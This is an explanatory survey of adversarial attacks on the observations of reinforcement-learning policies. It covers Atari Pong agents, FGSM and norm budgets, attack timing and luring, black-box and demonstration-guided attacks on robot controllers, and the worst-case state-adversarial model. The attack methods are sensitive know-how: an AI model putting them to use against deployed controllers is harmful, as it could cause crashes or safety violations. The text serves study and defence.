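# Adversarial perturbations to the observations of reinforcement-learning policies, and the limits of physically unrealistic inputs as a threat model

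## Policies, observations and threat models

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions. The program acts and collects rewards for good outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts it so that it collects more. The result is a policy, a function that maps the program's observations to its next action. In most current work, this function is a neural network. Such policies play video games, control robots and drive cars, but small, carefully computed changes to their inputs can make them act badly.

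Most research on these attacks lets the attacker change the policy's input directly. An attacker outside a laboratory may have no way to do that, and the altered input may be one that no physical situation would produce. How much the attacks reveal about real dangers therefore depends on what the policy receives as input and how that input reaches it.

### Learning to play Pong

Pong is an early video game, a simple version of table tennis in which each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The *agent* is the program that plays the right-hand paddle. Everything else, including the computer-controlled paddle on the left, is the *environment*. At each step the agent chooses an *action*. Farama's *Pong*, the documentation page for a widely used version, lists six actions. As *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) points out, three are duplicates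 because the fire button has no effect of its own, so the only distinct actions are moving up, moving down and staying put.

The *state*, written s, is the true condition of the game, including the positions of the ball and paddles, the ball's direction and the score. According to Farama's *Environments* page, the Atari console has 128 bytes of memory to store it. Players see only the screen, and in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks on seven Atari games from the screen alone. The agent receives an *observation*, o = h(s), where h stands for everything that happens between the true state and the policy's input.

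An observation usually holds less than the state. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so many states look alike. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees a door: the same image could come from many places, each of which may need a different action. Mnih and colleagues dealt with the problem by showing the network the last four frames together. (Strictly, then, h takes in the last few states and not just one. With a real sensor it also includes random noise.)

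The environment answers each action with a *reward*. In Pong the agent gains a point when the ball passes the opponent and loses one when it misses. Training aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count. As a rule of thumb, the agent looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99. In a game that runs at 60 frames a second, with an action chosen every fourth frame, 100 steps last just under seven seconds.

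The *value function* V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps following its policy. The related function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. These functions matter for attacks because the harm from one bad action can be delayed and indirect. In Pong, a wrong move can lose a point only later, when the ball gets past the paddle, and the agent may have time to recover before then.

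Mnih and colleagues trained a network to estimate Q. Two layers of filters pick out local patterns in the stacked frames, and a further layer combines them to produce one number for each action, the estimate of its Q value. The agent takes the action with the highest number. Other training methods produce a network that outputs a probability for each action, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. Either way, the weights stay fixed after training, and the network is a function from observation to action. The trained agent under attack is called the *victim*.

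Changing an agent's observations has no effect if the agent ignores them. Farama warns that this can happen in Atari games, which are entirely deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves without using the screen. Some versions of the games therefore repeat the previous action at random, a quarter of the time, which forces the agent to respond to what is on the screen.

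### From the world to an action

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a deployed model as part of a pipeline in which sensors collect data, software processes them, the model computes an output and another system acts on it. An adversary can interfere at each stage. For a policy, it is useful to divide the pipeline into slightly finer stages.

| Stage | In Pong | In a car that steers by camera | What an attacker could do there |
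|---|---|---|---|
| World | Ball, paddles and score in the console's memory | Road, signs, other traffic | Place objects, change conditions, play the other side |
| Sensor | None; the emulator draws the picture | Lens and camera chip | Shine light into the lens, cover part of it |
| Digital frame | 210 × 160 pixels in three colours, each value from 0 to 255 | The stored or transmitted image | Overwrite pixel values |
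| Preprocessing | Greyscale, shrinking, stacking | Similar steps | Alter the code, or exploit what it keeps |
| Network input | 84 × 84 × 4 numbers | An array of numbers | Overwrite the numbers the network reads |
| Network | Trained weights | Trained weights | Change the weights |
| Action | Up, down, stay | Steering and braking | Override the command |

An *observation attack* changes the policy's input directly without changing the true state. It requires *write access*, the ability to set values after the sensor has produced them, so the attacker must control some point between the digital frame and the network input. In an *environment attack*, the attacker changes only the world, and the sensor and software carry that change into the policy's input. Interference at the sensor fits neither description neatly. Shining a light into a camera lens, for example, alters the image without changing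 the road or setting pixel values directly.

The bottom two rows differ because an attacker who controls the weights or the steering does not need deceptive observations. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets: environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Tampering with rewards harms a policy only during training, because a finished policy no longer learns from them.

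An attack on observations affects the environment indirectly, through the victim's actions. The victim chooses an action based on the perturbed observation, but the game's next state and the reward depend on that action and the true state. If the perturbation makes the network respond as though the ball were lower than it is, the paddle moves down and the victim loses the point.

An attacker can reach any stage by altering an earlier one, as *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes in its own list of stages. But whatever enters early has to survive everything that comes after, and in Atari a good deal does not survive. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out a current version of the preprocessing:

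1. The agent's action runs for four frames. The software keeps the last two and takes the brighter value at each pixel, because some Atari objects flicker.
2. It turns colour into brightness with the formula Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B.
3. It shrinks the picture to 84 × 84.
4. It stacks the four most recent results.

If an attacker could alter only what appears on the screen, a change confined to the first two of the four frames would never reach the network. A dark speck that lasted for one frame would not reach it either, because preprocessing keeps the brighter value of each pixel. Swapping a pure red of 255 for a pure green of 130 would have no effect, because both convert to a brightness of about 76. Resizing may also erase small objects. In the game Venture the player is a dot, and *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* adds a step to stop the resizing from smoothing it away.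 Mnih and colleagues also cropped the picture to the playing area, and preprocessing of this sort removes the score from most games.

Writing to the network input avoids all of these filters. It also lets the attacker choose a new perturbation at each decision. Each processed frame stays in the stack for four decisions, so a change made to a frame before stacking persists through all four. An attacker who writes to the finished stack can alter the same frame differently from one decision to the next, giving the network two different versions of the same moment.

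### Adversarial examples

The term *adversarial example* has a broad and a narrow sense. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts the broad sense, which covers any input, whatever it resembles, that an attacker has designed to make a model err. In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is a small change to an input that the model handled correctly. The narrow sense goes back to work on image classifiers. Szegedy and co-authors took pictures that a leading network labelled correctly and changed the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and the network gave a different label.

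Extending adversarial examples from image classifiers to policies requires an extra assumption, because a frame of Pong has no label giving the correct action. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) assume that the policy is good at its task and treat the action it ranks highest on the unaltered input as correct. This is reasonable for a strong player, but a changed action is not always a worse one. When the ball is at the far end of the table, it hardly matters whether the paddle moves up or stays still.

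### How small is a small change?

The usual measures of a change are *norms*, which reduce a list of differences to one number. For example, an image might have three pixels with brightness 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If an attacker changes these values to 0.53, 0.16 and 0.80, the differences are 0.03, −0.04 and 0.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single difference, ignoring signs: 0.04.
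- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the differences, again ignoring signs: 0.07.

A *norm ball* is the set of all observations within a distance ε of the true one, and ε is the *perturbation budget*. For a three-pixel image and ε = 0.05, the ℓ∞ ball is a cube centred on the true image, with sides of 0.10. The ℓ2 ball is a sphere of radius 0.05. The ℓ1 ball is an octahedron whose corners lie 0.05 from the centre, and each corner differs from the true image in only one pixel. The altered image above is inside the cube, on the surface of the sphere and outside the octahedron.

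The kind of change an attacker makes depends on which norm is limited. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm favors tiny changes everywhere, while a limit on the ℓ1 norm lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in a few pixels. To compare the norms on equal terms, Huang and colleagues set each limit to the size, in that norm, of a perturbation that shifts every input number by ε. An Atari input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. At ε = 0.001, the ℓ∞ attacker may change each number by a thousandth of the range from black to white. The ℓ1 attacker may make changes that add up to 28,224 × 0.001, or about 28, times that range, which is enough to turn 28 black pixels white.

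A norm measures how much pixel values differ, regardless of whether Pong could produce the frame. If the Pong ball moves by its own width, some pixels go from bright to dark and others from dark to bright, so the new frame is ordinary but lies far outside any small ℓ∞ ball around the old one. Nearly every image inside that ℓ∞ ball is one the game would never produce.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

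A *threat model* states an attacker's goal, knowledge and access. Gilmer and colleagues consider these three separately and call access the "action space". The US standards institute, NIST (2025), also separates goals, capabilities and knowledge in its classification of attacks on machine learning.

The attacker's goal may be *untargeted*, where any error will do, or *targeted*, where the attacker wants a specific error. Against a Pong policy, an untargeted attacker tries to lower the return in any way, while a targeted attacker might try to make the paddle move down at a chosen moment.

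The terms *white-box* and *black-box* describe what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the victim's network, including its weights, and can compute how the output responds to each input number. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge, but definitions differ on what it has instead. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), it can see the model's inputs and outputs. Huang and colleagues give the attacker access to the training environment, so that it can train a similar policy and practise attacks on that. In one version, the attacker also knows the training algorithm and the network's architecture, and in the other it knows neither.

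Access covers which stage of the chain the attacker can alter, how often and by how much. A norm ball limits only how much, and the terms "white-box" and "black-box" don't describe access. In both of Huang and colleagues' black-box versions, the attacker still writes to the network input, as in the white-box version. The difference is how well the attacker can work out what to write. Conversely, someone who has copied the weights from a car's computer but can only paint the road in front of the car is a white-box attacker without write access to the network input.

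## How small changes to observations mislead a policy

A network's weights determine how its output changes when one input number rises slightly. The list of these changes, one for each input, is the *gradient* of the output with respect to the input. An attacker who can compute it knows which inputs to raise, which to lower and which hardly matter. Most attacks on observations use such a gradient, taken from either the victim's network or a substitute.

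### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how tiny changes add up in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and sums the results. Suppose such a model plays Pong and tends to move the paddle up when the sum is high and down when it is low. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε can lower the sum most by lowering every input that has a positive weight and raising every input that has a negative one, each by ε. If the output is g(x) = wᵀx, the perturbation that raises it most is η = ε sign(w), and the one that lowers it most is −η. With n inputs and weights of average size m, either perturbation changes the output by εmn.

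An Atari policy that reads four frames of 84 × 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs. If each weight has size 0.1 and ε = 0.001, changing one input moves the sum by at most 0.0001. An attacker who changes every input in the direction that matches the sign of its weight moves the sum by 28,224 × 0.0001, or about 2.8. If the attacker instead raised or lower each input at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be 0.0001 × √28,224, or about 0.017, which is 168 times smaller.

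If the model converts its sum g into a probability with the standard formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), it moves up 90% of the time when the sum is 2.2. The computed perturbation lowers the sum by 2.8, to about −0.6, and the probability to 35%. The coin-toss perturbation changes the probability by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The number of inputs matters as much as ε does. With the same weights and ε, perturbing an observation of only eight numbers would move the sum by 0.0008.

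Neural networks are not linear, but the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) treats them as if they were, in a small region around the current input. It replaces the weights w with the gradient of a *loss* J, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer y:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as one training step on a single example.

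This crude approximation works, but it is less certain why. Goodfellow and co-authors argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on image classifiers by following the straight line from an ordinary input to its FGSM version. The two ends lay in different linear regions of the network, and the output bent more along that line than along lines in random directions. The linear argument therefore explains how small changes accumulate, but it does not fully explain why trained networks fail.

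### From a label to an action

For the correct answer y, Huang and colleagues use the policy's own top-ranked action. If a* is that action and π(a*|o) is the probability that the policy gives it, the loss is

$$J = -\log \pi(a^*\,|\,o)$$

When the policy gives a* a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and when the probability is 0.35, the loss is 1.05. Raising the loss therefore makes the policy less likely to take its favoured action, but it doesn't let the attacker choose which action replaces it.

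Networks that estimate Q-values need one more step. Such a network, known as a *deep Q-network* or DQN, always takes the action with the highest estimate, so its "probabilities" are 1 for that action and 0 for the rest. A minute change in the input usually leaves them exactly as they were, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore convert the estimates into graded probabilities with the *softmax* function:

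$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(o,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(o,b)}}$$

For example, Q-values of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 become probabilities of 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. Only the attacker uses these probabilities in its calculation. The victim takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the attacker has to close the gap of 0.2 between the top two Q-values to change that action.

The formula with the sign function makes the best use of the budget when the limit is on the ℓ∞ norm. Huang and colleagues also derived formulas for the other two norms, with budgets matched as described earlier. The table shows all three formulas applied to an input of three numbers, with ε = 0.01 and a gradient of (0.5, −2, 0.1). The last column gives the rise in loss predicted by the linear approximation.

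| Limit on | Rule | Perturbation | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ norm | Change every input by ε, in the direction of its gradient | (0.010, −0.010, 0.010) | 0.026 |
| ℓ2 norm | Change inputs in proportion to the gradient, up to a total length of ε√d, where d is the number of inputs | (0.004, −0.017, 0.001) | 0.036 |
| ℓ1 norm | Spend a total of εd on the inputs with the largest gradients, pushing each as far as it will go | (0, −0.030, 0) | 0.060 |

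The order in the last column holds for any gradient, provided that the pixels have room to change. Under the linear approximation, the ℓ1 version is predicted to do at least as much damage as the ℓ2 version, and the ℓ2 version at least as much as the ℓ∞ version. Comparisons at equal ε therefore favour the ℓ1 attacker. The approximation is also least reliable for that attacker, because turning a pixel from black to white is a large change.

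### The first results on Atari games

Three groups published attacks of this kind in 2017, all on small networks that played Atari games. Huang and colleagues covered the widest range, with four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). TRPO and A3C produce action probabilities directly. For each combination of game and algorithm, the group trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best. Only one policy qualified for some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest. Each reported score is an average over ten plays.

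The attack lowered scores in every game and for every algorithm. In many cases, an ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.001 cut the policy's score by half or more, even though that change is smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. At equal ε, the ℓ1 attack lowered scores the most, as the linear approximation predicts, and it changed only a few pixels.

In one easily interpreted example, a DQN policy was about to make a good move in Pong when an ℓ1 attack used its budget to add a patch of bright pixels below the ball. The patch looked like a second ball, and the policy responded to it, missed the real one and lost the point. The attack was not given a description of a ball. It changed those pixels because the gradient was largest where a ball would have changed the policy's choice. The ℓ∞ version of the attack also made the policy miss, but it used a faint pattern across the whole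 frame that a person would not recognise as anything.

DQN policies lost more performance than the others, especially under ℓ∞ perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that a DQN always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so a tiny change can switch the action when two estimates are nearly equal. The same change would only shift the action probabilities in a policy that samples its actions.

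### Perturbations that transfer

The black-box attacks described earlier work only if perturbations computed on the attacker's own policy also mislead the victim. Perturbations transfer this way between image classifiers, which usually learn from the same pictures if they are built for the same task. There was reason to doubt that they would transfer between policies, because each policy gathers its own training data by playing. Two policies that start from different random weights see different situations and might come to rely on different features of the screen.

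Huang and colleagues found that perturbations transfer between policies, with some loss of effect. Perturbations did the most damage when computed on the victim itself, less when computed on another policy trained with the same algorithm, and least when computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm. Even this last kind significantly lowered scores in most games, especially at larger values of ε. With the ℓ1 norm, perturbations from a different algorithm in most combinations worked nearly as well as those computed on the victim.

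Later evidence from robot control suggests that how well a perturbation transfers between networks depends heavily on the task. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) covers robot arms controlled by five types of network, all trained by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. On a task called Can, a simple imitation network succeeded 72% of the time under random noise but only 1% under a fixed perturbation computed on another type, a diffusion policy. For a third type, the rates were 93% and 50%. On an easier task, Lift, the simple network and the third type still succeeded 93% and 100% of the time under the corresponding perturbation.

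### Is it the computation or just the noise?

In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) tested whether random noise disrupts a policy trained on clean game frames as easily as changes computed from the gradient. They used one A3C agent that played Pong from single frames of 42 × 42 pixels. They added noise to every frame, drawing each pixel's change uniformly between 0 and a maximum. The agent played almost as well as before with a maximum of 0.02, but played very badly at 0.05. FGSM, which uses the gradient, succeeded with ε = 0.001.

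That is a roughly fiftyfold difference. The linear argument gives a similar figure: with 42 × 42 = 1,764 inputs, coin-toss noise would need to be √1,764 = 42 times larger than a computed perturbation to have the same effect. The agreement is only rough because Kos and Song's noise always brightened pixels, so it did not average out to zero.

Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that even small random noise significantly lowered the scores of ordinary Atari agents. They attributed this to the training data, because Atari frames lack the noise and lighting changes found in photographs, so the agents never learn to ignore them. To check that their own attacks did more than add noise, they tested them only on agents trained with random noise, and the attacks still succeeded. So the computed direction of a perturbation matters, but a drop in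 score under attack is weak evidence of this unless the experiment also tests random noise of the same size.

### Choosing when to attack

A classifier labels each image separately, so an attack succeeds if the label is wrong, and the next image is unaffected. When the target is a policy, many changed actions do no harm, but the attacker gets a new chance at every step and can combine several minor errors into a serious one. The attacker can also choose which steps to disturb, though an episode of 100 steps allows 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try.

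Kos and Song compared schedules for perturbing the frames given to their Pong agent, all with ε = 0.001. Perturbing only every tenth frame had little effect. Computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. Neighbouring frames are so alike that a perturbation made for one also misleads the policy on the next.

They then perturbed frames only when the victim's own value function gave an estimate above a threshold, aiming to attack when the agent was close to scoring. This did far more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, with a similar number of perturbed frames per episode (about 120, compared with 125).

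A high value is an imperfect sign of a critical moment. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the agent is certain to score, so the value is high, but nothing it does can change the outcome. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured instead how much the choice of action seems to matter to the agent:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a\,|\,s) - \min_a \pi(a\,|\,s)$$

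If the policy gives its three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, then c = 0.85. If it gives them 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, then c = 0.03. The attacker acts only when c reaches a chosen threshold. For a DQN, the softmax again gives the probabilities. In Lin and colleagues' Pong example, c is small while the ball is far away, and a perturbation then does the agent no harm. As the ball nears the paddle, c is large, and a perturbation switches the action from up to down, so the agent loses the point.

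Lin and colleagues also chose the replacement action, which was the one the victim ranked lowest. To induce it, they used a method by Carlini and Wagner that is slower than FGSM and searches for a small change that makes a network give a particular output. Across five games, with DQN and A3C agents, attacking a quarter of the steps on average did as much damage as attacking all of them.

Their results agree only partly with those of Huang and colleagues on which agents are more vulnerable. They found DQN agents more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of the games, but not in Pong, one of the games where Huang and colleagues had found DQN especially vulnerable. The two groups used different attacks and tested few agents, so neither result is strong evidence about the algorithms in general.

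### Luring a policy to a chosen state

If an attacker can decide which action the victim takes at each step, it can try to steer. Lin and colleagues called this the *enchanting attack* and built it from two parts, a model that predicts future frames and a search over sequences of actions:

1. The attacker trains a network on recorded play to predict the frame that will follow a given series of actions.
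2. From the current state, it samples 2,000 possible action sequences, predicts where each would end and keeps the 400 that end closest to the target. It samples again from sequences like those, and after a few rounds settles on a plan.
3. It computes a perturbation that makes the victim take the first action in the plan.
4. The game moves on, and the attacker plans afresh from the new state, in case the victim did not do as intended.

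The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games for targets up to about 40 steps away, which is less than three seconds of play at the usual four frames per step. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the prediction model was less accurate. Lin and colleagues picked the targets by letting the game run under random actions and recording where it ended up, so every target was reachable and none was chosen for being dangerous. Steering a victim into a rare and harmful state could be much harder.

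These tactics are heuristics. FGSM accounts only for a perturbation's effect on the next action, and the timing rules are guesses about which actions matter later. The strongest attacker would choose each perturbation for its effect on the rest of the episode. Choosing them this way is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, and it is the starting point for the formal worst-case models in the next section.

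### Attacks that need less knowledge

The attacks of 2017 required either the victim's weights or access to its training environment. Later work has relaxed these requirements in different ways.

Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the gradient by querying the victim policy with slightly altered inputs. The direct method raises and then lowers each input in turn, which takes two queries per input, or 56,448 for a single Atari observation. They reduced this number by testing inputs at random and then concentrating on the neighbours of those with large gradients, since large gradients tend to cluster in one part of an image. Even so, they judged the method too slow to compute a new perturbation for every frame in real time.

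Inkawhich and colleagues developed an attack that needs neither queries to the victim nor access to the environment. The attacker only eavesdrops on the victim as it plays and trains a substitute on what it records. The substitute learns to predict the victim's next action if the attacker sees frames and actions, future reward if it sees frames and rewards, and the next frame if it sees only frames.

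Perturbations computed on the action predictor worked about as well as those from a rival policy trained in the victim's environment. The reward predictor generally needed a larger ε. The frame predictor was weaker still, except in Breakout, where it roughly matched the others even though it does not choose actions. So a perturbation seems to transfer as long as the substitute depends on the same parts of the picture as the victim does.

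The attacker also has little time to compute a perturbation. At 60 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds, and the victim uses part of that time to respond. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) compute the perturbation before the attack. Their attacker records one episode, keeps the states in which the choice of action matters most, and goes through them one at a time to build a single perturbation. Wherever the current perturbation fails to change the victim's action, the attacker adds the smallest extra change that succeeds, then trims the total to keep it within the size limit. The attacker stops once the perturbation works on 95% of the recorded states, or after a fixed number of rounds.

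Preparing the patterns for Pong took between 11 and 138 seconds. Adding a finished pattern to a frame then took 0.027 milliseconds. FGSM took 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds, which is also fast enough to run between frames. An earlier scheme from Xiao and colleagues, which averages gradients over the first frames of an episode, took more than five seconds during play. With ε = 0.01, the precomputed patterns made a DQN agent that had been winning Pong by 21 points lose by about 20 or 21. Simulated walking robots were harder to mislead and required an ε of about 0.2. In those tasks, the attack worked by lowering the victim's estimate of its future reward, which does not always change its actions.

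Tekgul and Marchal's attack is still white-box, because the attacker copies the victim's weights, but the attacker no longer needs to see the current observation. FGSM computes a perturbation for the whole stack of four frames. The victim has already stored three of those frames, so the attacker has to rewrite the victim's memory to apply the perturbation. One version of Tekgul and Marchal's attack uses the same pattern for every frame, so the attacker can add it to each new frame as it arrives.

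Some black-box attacks now also target the long-run return instead of the next action. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to perturb the camera images that simulated robots act on, guided by a second network that estimates the victim's total reward under attack. The attacker queries the victim during training but not during the attack. On a running task, the victim's reward fell to 1.6, compared with 150.7 under a repeated form of FGSM that had full access to the victim's weights, so in this case the attack's objective mattered more than access to the weights.

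### An attack from recorded demonstrations

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, went furthest in removing knowledge of the victim. Their victims are controllers that learn to earn reward while keeping safety violations, such as speeding, below a limit. The attacker has no weights and makes no queries. All it has from the victim is 20 recorded episodes of normal, safe behaviour, which it uses to build three models:

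- **A danger score.** The attacker trains a policy of its own in an environment that matches the victim's task, and then a network that separates the states this policy reaches from the states in the recordings. The network never sees a label that says what is actually unsafe. A high score means "unlike the safe demonstrations".
- **A substitute policy.** This is the attacker's own policy from the same process.
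- **A prediction model.** It learns from the recordings which observation follows a given observation and action.

During the attack, these models form a chain. A candidate perturbation changes the substitute's action, the prediction model turns that action into an expected next observation, and the danger score rates that observation. The attacker uses the gradient through the chain to adjust the perturbation in 25 small steps, then gives the perturbed observation to the real victim.

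Fan and colleagues tested the attack in five simulated environments, with three budgets in each. It caused more safety violations than random perturbations of the same size in 12 of the 15 conditions, and in 7 of those it also caused more than attacks that used the victim's own estimates of reward and cost. Random noise caused more violations in the other three conditions, all at low or middle budgets. In one of the largest effects, the average number of violations on a driving task rose from 0.1 to 257 in a 300-step episode. In another driving simulator, violations rose from almost none to about 12 per episode while total reward fell by only 4%, so the damage could go unnoticed if only reward were measured.

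The attacker can use recorded demonstrations from a different controller for the same task. The median violation count was then 1.03 times the count with the victim's own demonstrations. Withholding a controller's weights and logs therefore gives little protection if someone else has published safe demonstrations of the task.

Fan and colleagues also ran the attack on a small, real wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack and in none of 20 runs without one. Random perturbations of the same size caused no exits in five runs. The policy reads the robot's speed, its rate of turn, and 128 numbers that a separate network extracts from the camera image. The attacker altered these 130 inputs directly, rather than changing anything the camera could record. Fan and colleagues describe their threat model as a compromised perception pipeline.

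### The requirement that remains

The attacks differ widely in what the attacker must know, but all of them need write access.

| Attack | What the attacker has beforehand | What it computes during play | What it alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, white-box | Victim's weights | A new perturbation at each step | The whole network input |
| Huang and colleagues, transfer | Training environment | The same, on its own policy | The whole network input |
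| Lin and colleagues, luring | Victim's weights, recorded play | A plan and a perturbation at each step | The network input |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | Recorded frames, sometimes with actions or rewards | A perturbation on its substitute | The network input |
| Tekgul and Marchal, same pattern for every frame | Victim's weights, one recorded episode | Nothing | Each new frame |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 demonstrations, a matching environment | 25 gradient steps on its own models | The policy's observation |

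Current research uses the same setup. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) provides a standard set of tools for comparing attacks and defences. Each attack is a piece of code that sits between the environment's observation and the policy, and FGSM is one of the three included. The attacker in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) also changes only the observation.

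Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could obtain such access through malicious code in the software that processes a robot's images, or by interfering with a wireless link between the robot and the computer that controls it. Inkawhich and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a vehicle sends its camera feed over a network to a server that runs the policy. But when Xiao and colleagues classified attacks by whether someone could carry them out physically, they answered "no" for all ten of their observation attacks.

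An intruder in this position could also do cruder things than add a faint pattern. Tekgul and Marchal assume that their attacker cannot rewrite the victim's memory, because an attacker who could would not need adversarial perturbations. They also assume that it cannot swap one video frame for another, because this would be easy to detect. A small ε is therefore useful only where a person or program checks the observations.

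## The worst-case model of perturbed observations and training against it

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalised the strongest possible attack on a policy's observations as the *state-adversarial Markov decision process* and derived a training method from it. Much of the later work on attacks and defences uses their model.

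### One step of the model

An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, its rewards R(s, a, s′), the probability p(s′|s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the discount factor γ. Zhang and colleagues add an *adversary*, ν, and a *perturbation set*, B(s), which contains every observation that the adversary may show the victim when the true state is s. Each step then runs as follows:

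1. The environment is in state s.
2. The adversary picks an observation ν(s) from B(s).
3. The victim draws its action from π(a|ν(s)).
4. The environment pays the reward for taking that action in s, and moves on from s.

The perturbed observation affects only the third step. In the experiments, B(s) is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the true observation, which Zhang and colleagues also interpret as a range of sensor error. The adversary has no memory and always returns the same observation for the same state. FGSM with a fixed ε fits this description because the victim's weights do not change during the attack.

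### The best attack on a fixed policy

If the victim's policy is fixed, the adversary can treat the victim as part of the environment. The adversary sees a state and chooses an observation to show the victim, and the victim and the game together produce the next state and a reward. If the adversary's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, finding the best attack is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the actions are observations. There is therefore always a best attack that is deterministic.

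The victim's value under that attack, written Ṽ, satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\,|\,\hat s)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \tilde V(s')\;\big|\;s, a\,\big]$$

Here ŝ is the false observation, r is the reward for the step, and 𝔼 is the average over the next states s′ that action a can lead to from the true state s. The minimum covers the rest of the episode as well as the next reward, because Ṽ(s′) already includes the effect of every later attack.

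For a small task, a computer can solve the equation by guessing a value for every state and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 the error falls to 1% of its original size within 459 rounds. An Atari game has far too many states for this method.

### Why there may be no best policy

Finding the best policy is harder, because the adversary adapts to whatever policy the victim adopts. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example of three states arranged in a ring. In each state, the victim can stay or move to the next. It earns a reward of 1 for moving on from state 1, staying in state 2 or staying in state 3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary may show the victim any of the three states, and γ is 0.99.

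| Policy | Value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin in every state, under attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay, under attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on, under attack | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

The first policy is optimal without an adversary. Under attack it earns nothing. When it is in state 1, the adversary shows it state 2, so it stays. When it is in any other state, the adversary shows it state 1, so it moves on. Any deterministic policy that stays on some observations and moves on others fails in the same way. The coin-tossing policy ignores its observations, so the adversary cannot affect it, and it earns half the maximum from every state. Under attack, no deterministic policy does at least as well from all three states. In an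 ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as a random one.

An optimal policy would have to do at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. Here it would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, which requires always staying, whatever it observes. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from state 1, where the coin-tossing policy earns 50, so no optimal policy exists.

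This result is less bleak if policies are judged by their average over starting states. If all three states are equally likely, always staying is the best of these policies, with an average of 66.7. The impossibility result also applies only to policies that react to the current observation alone. A victim that remembered its last reward could stay for one step and, if that earned nothing, conclude that it was in state 1. It would then move once and stay in state 2 from then on, earning at least 99 from every start, whatever the adversary showed it.

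### A bound on the damage

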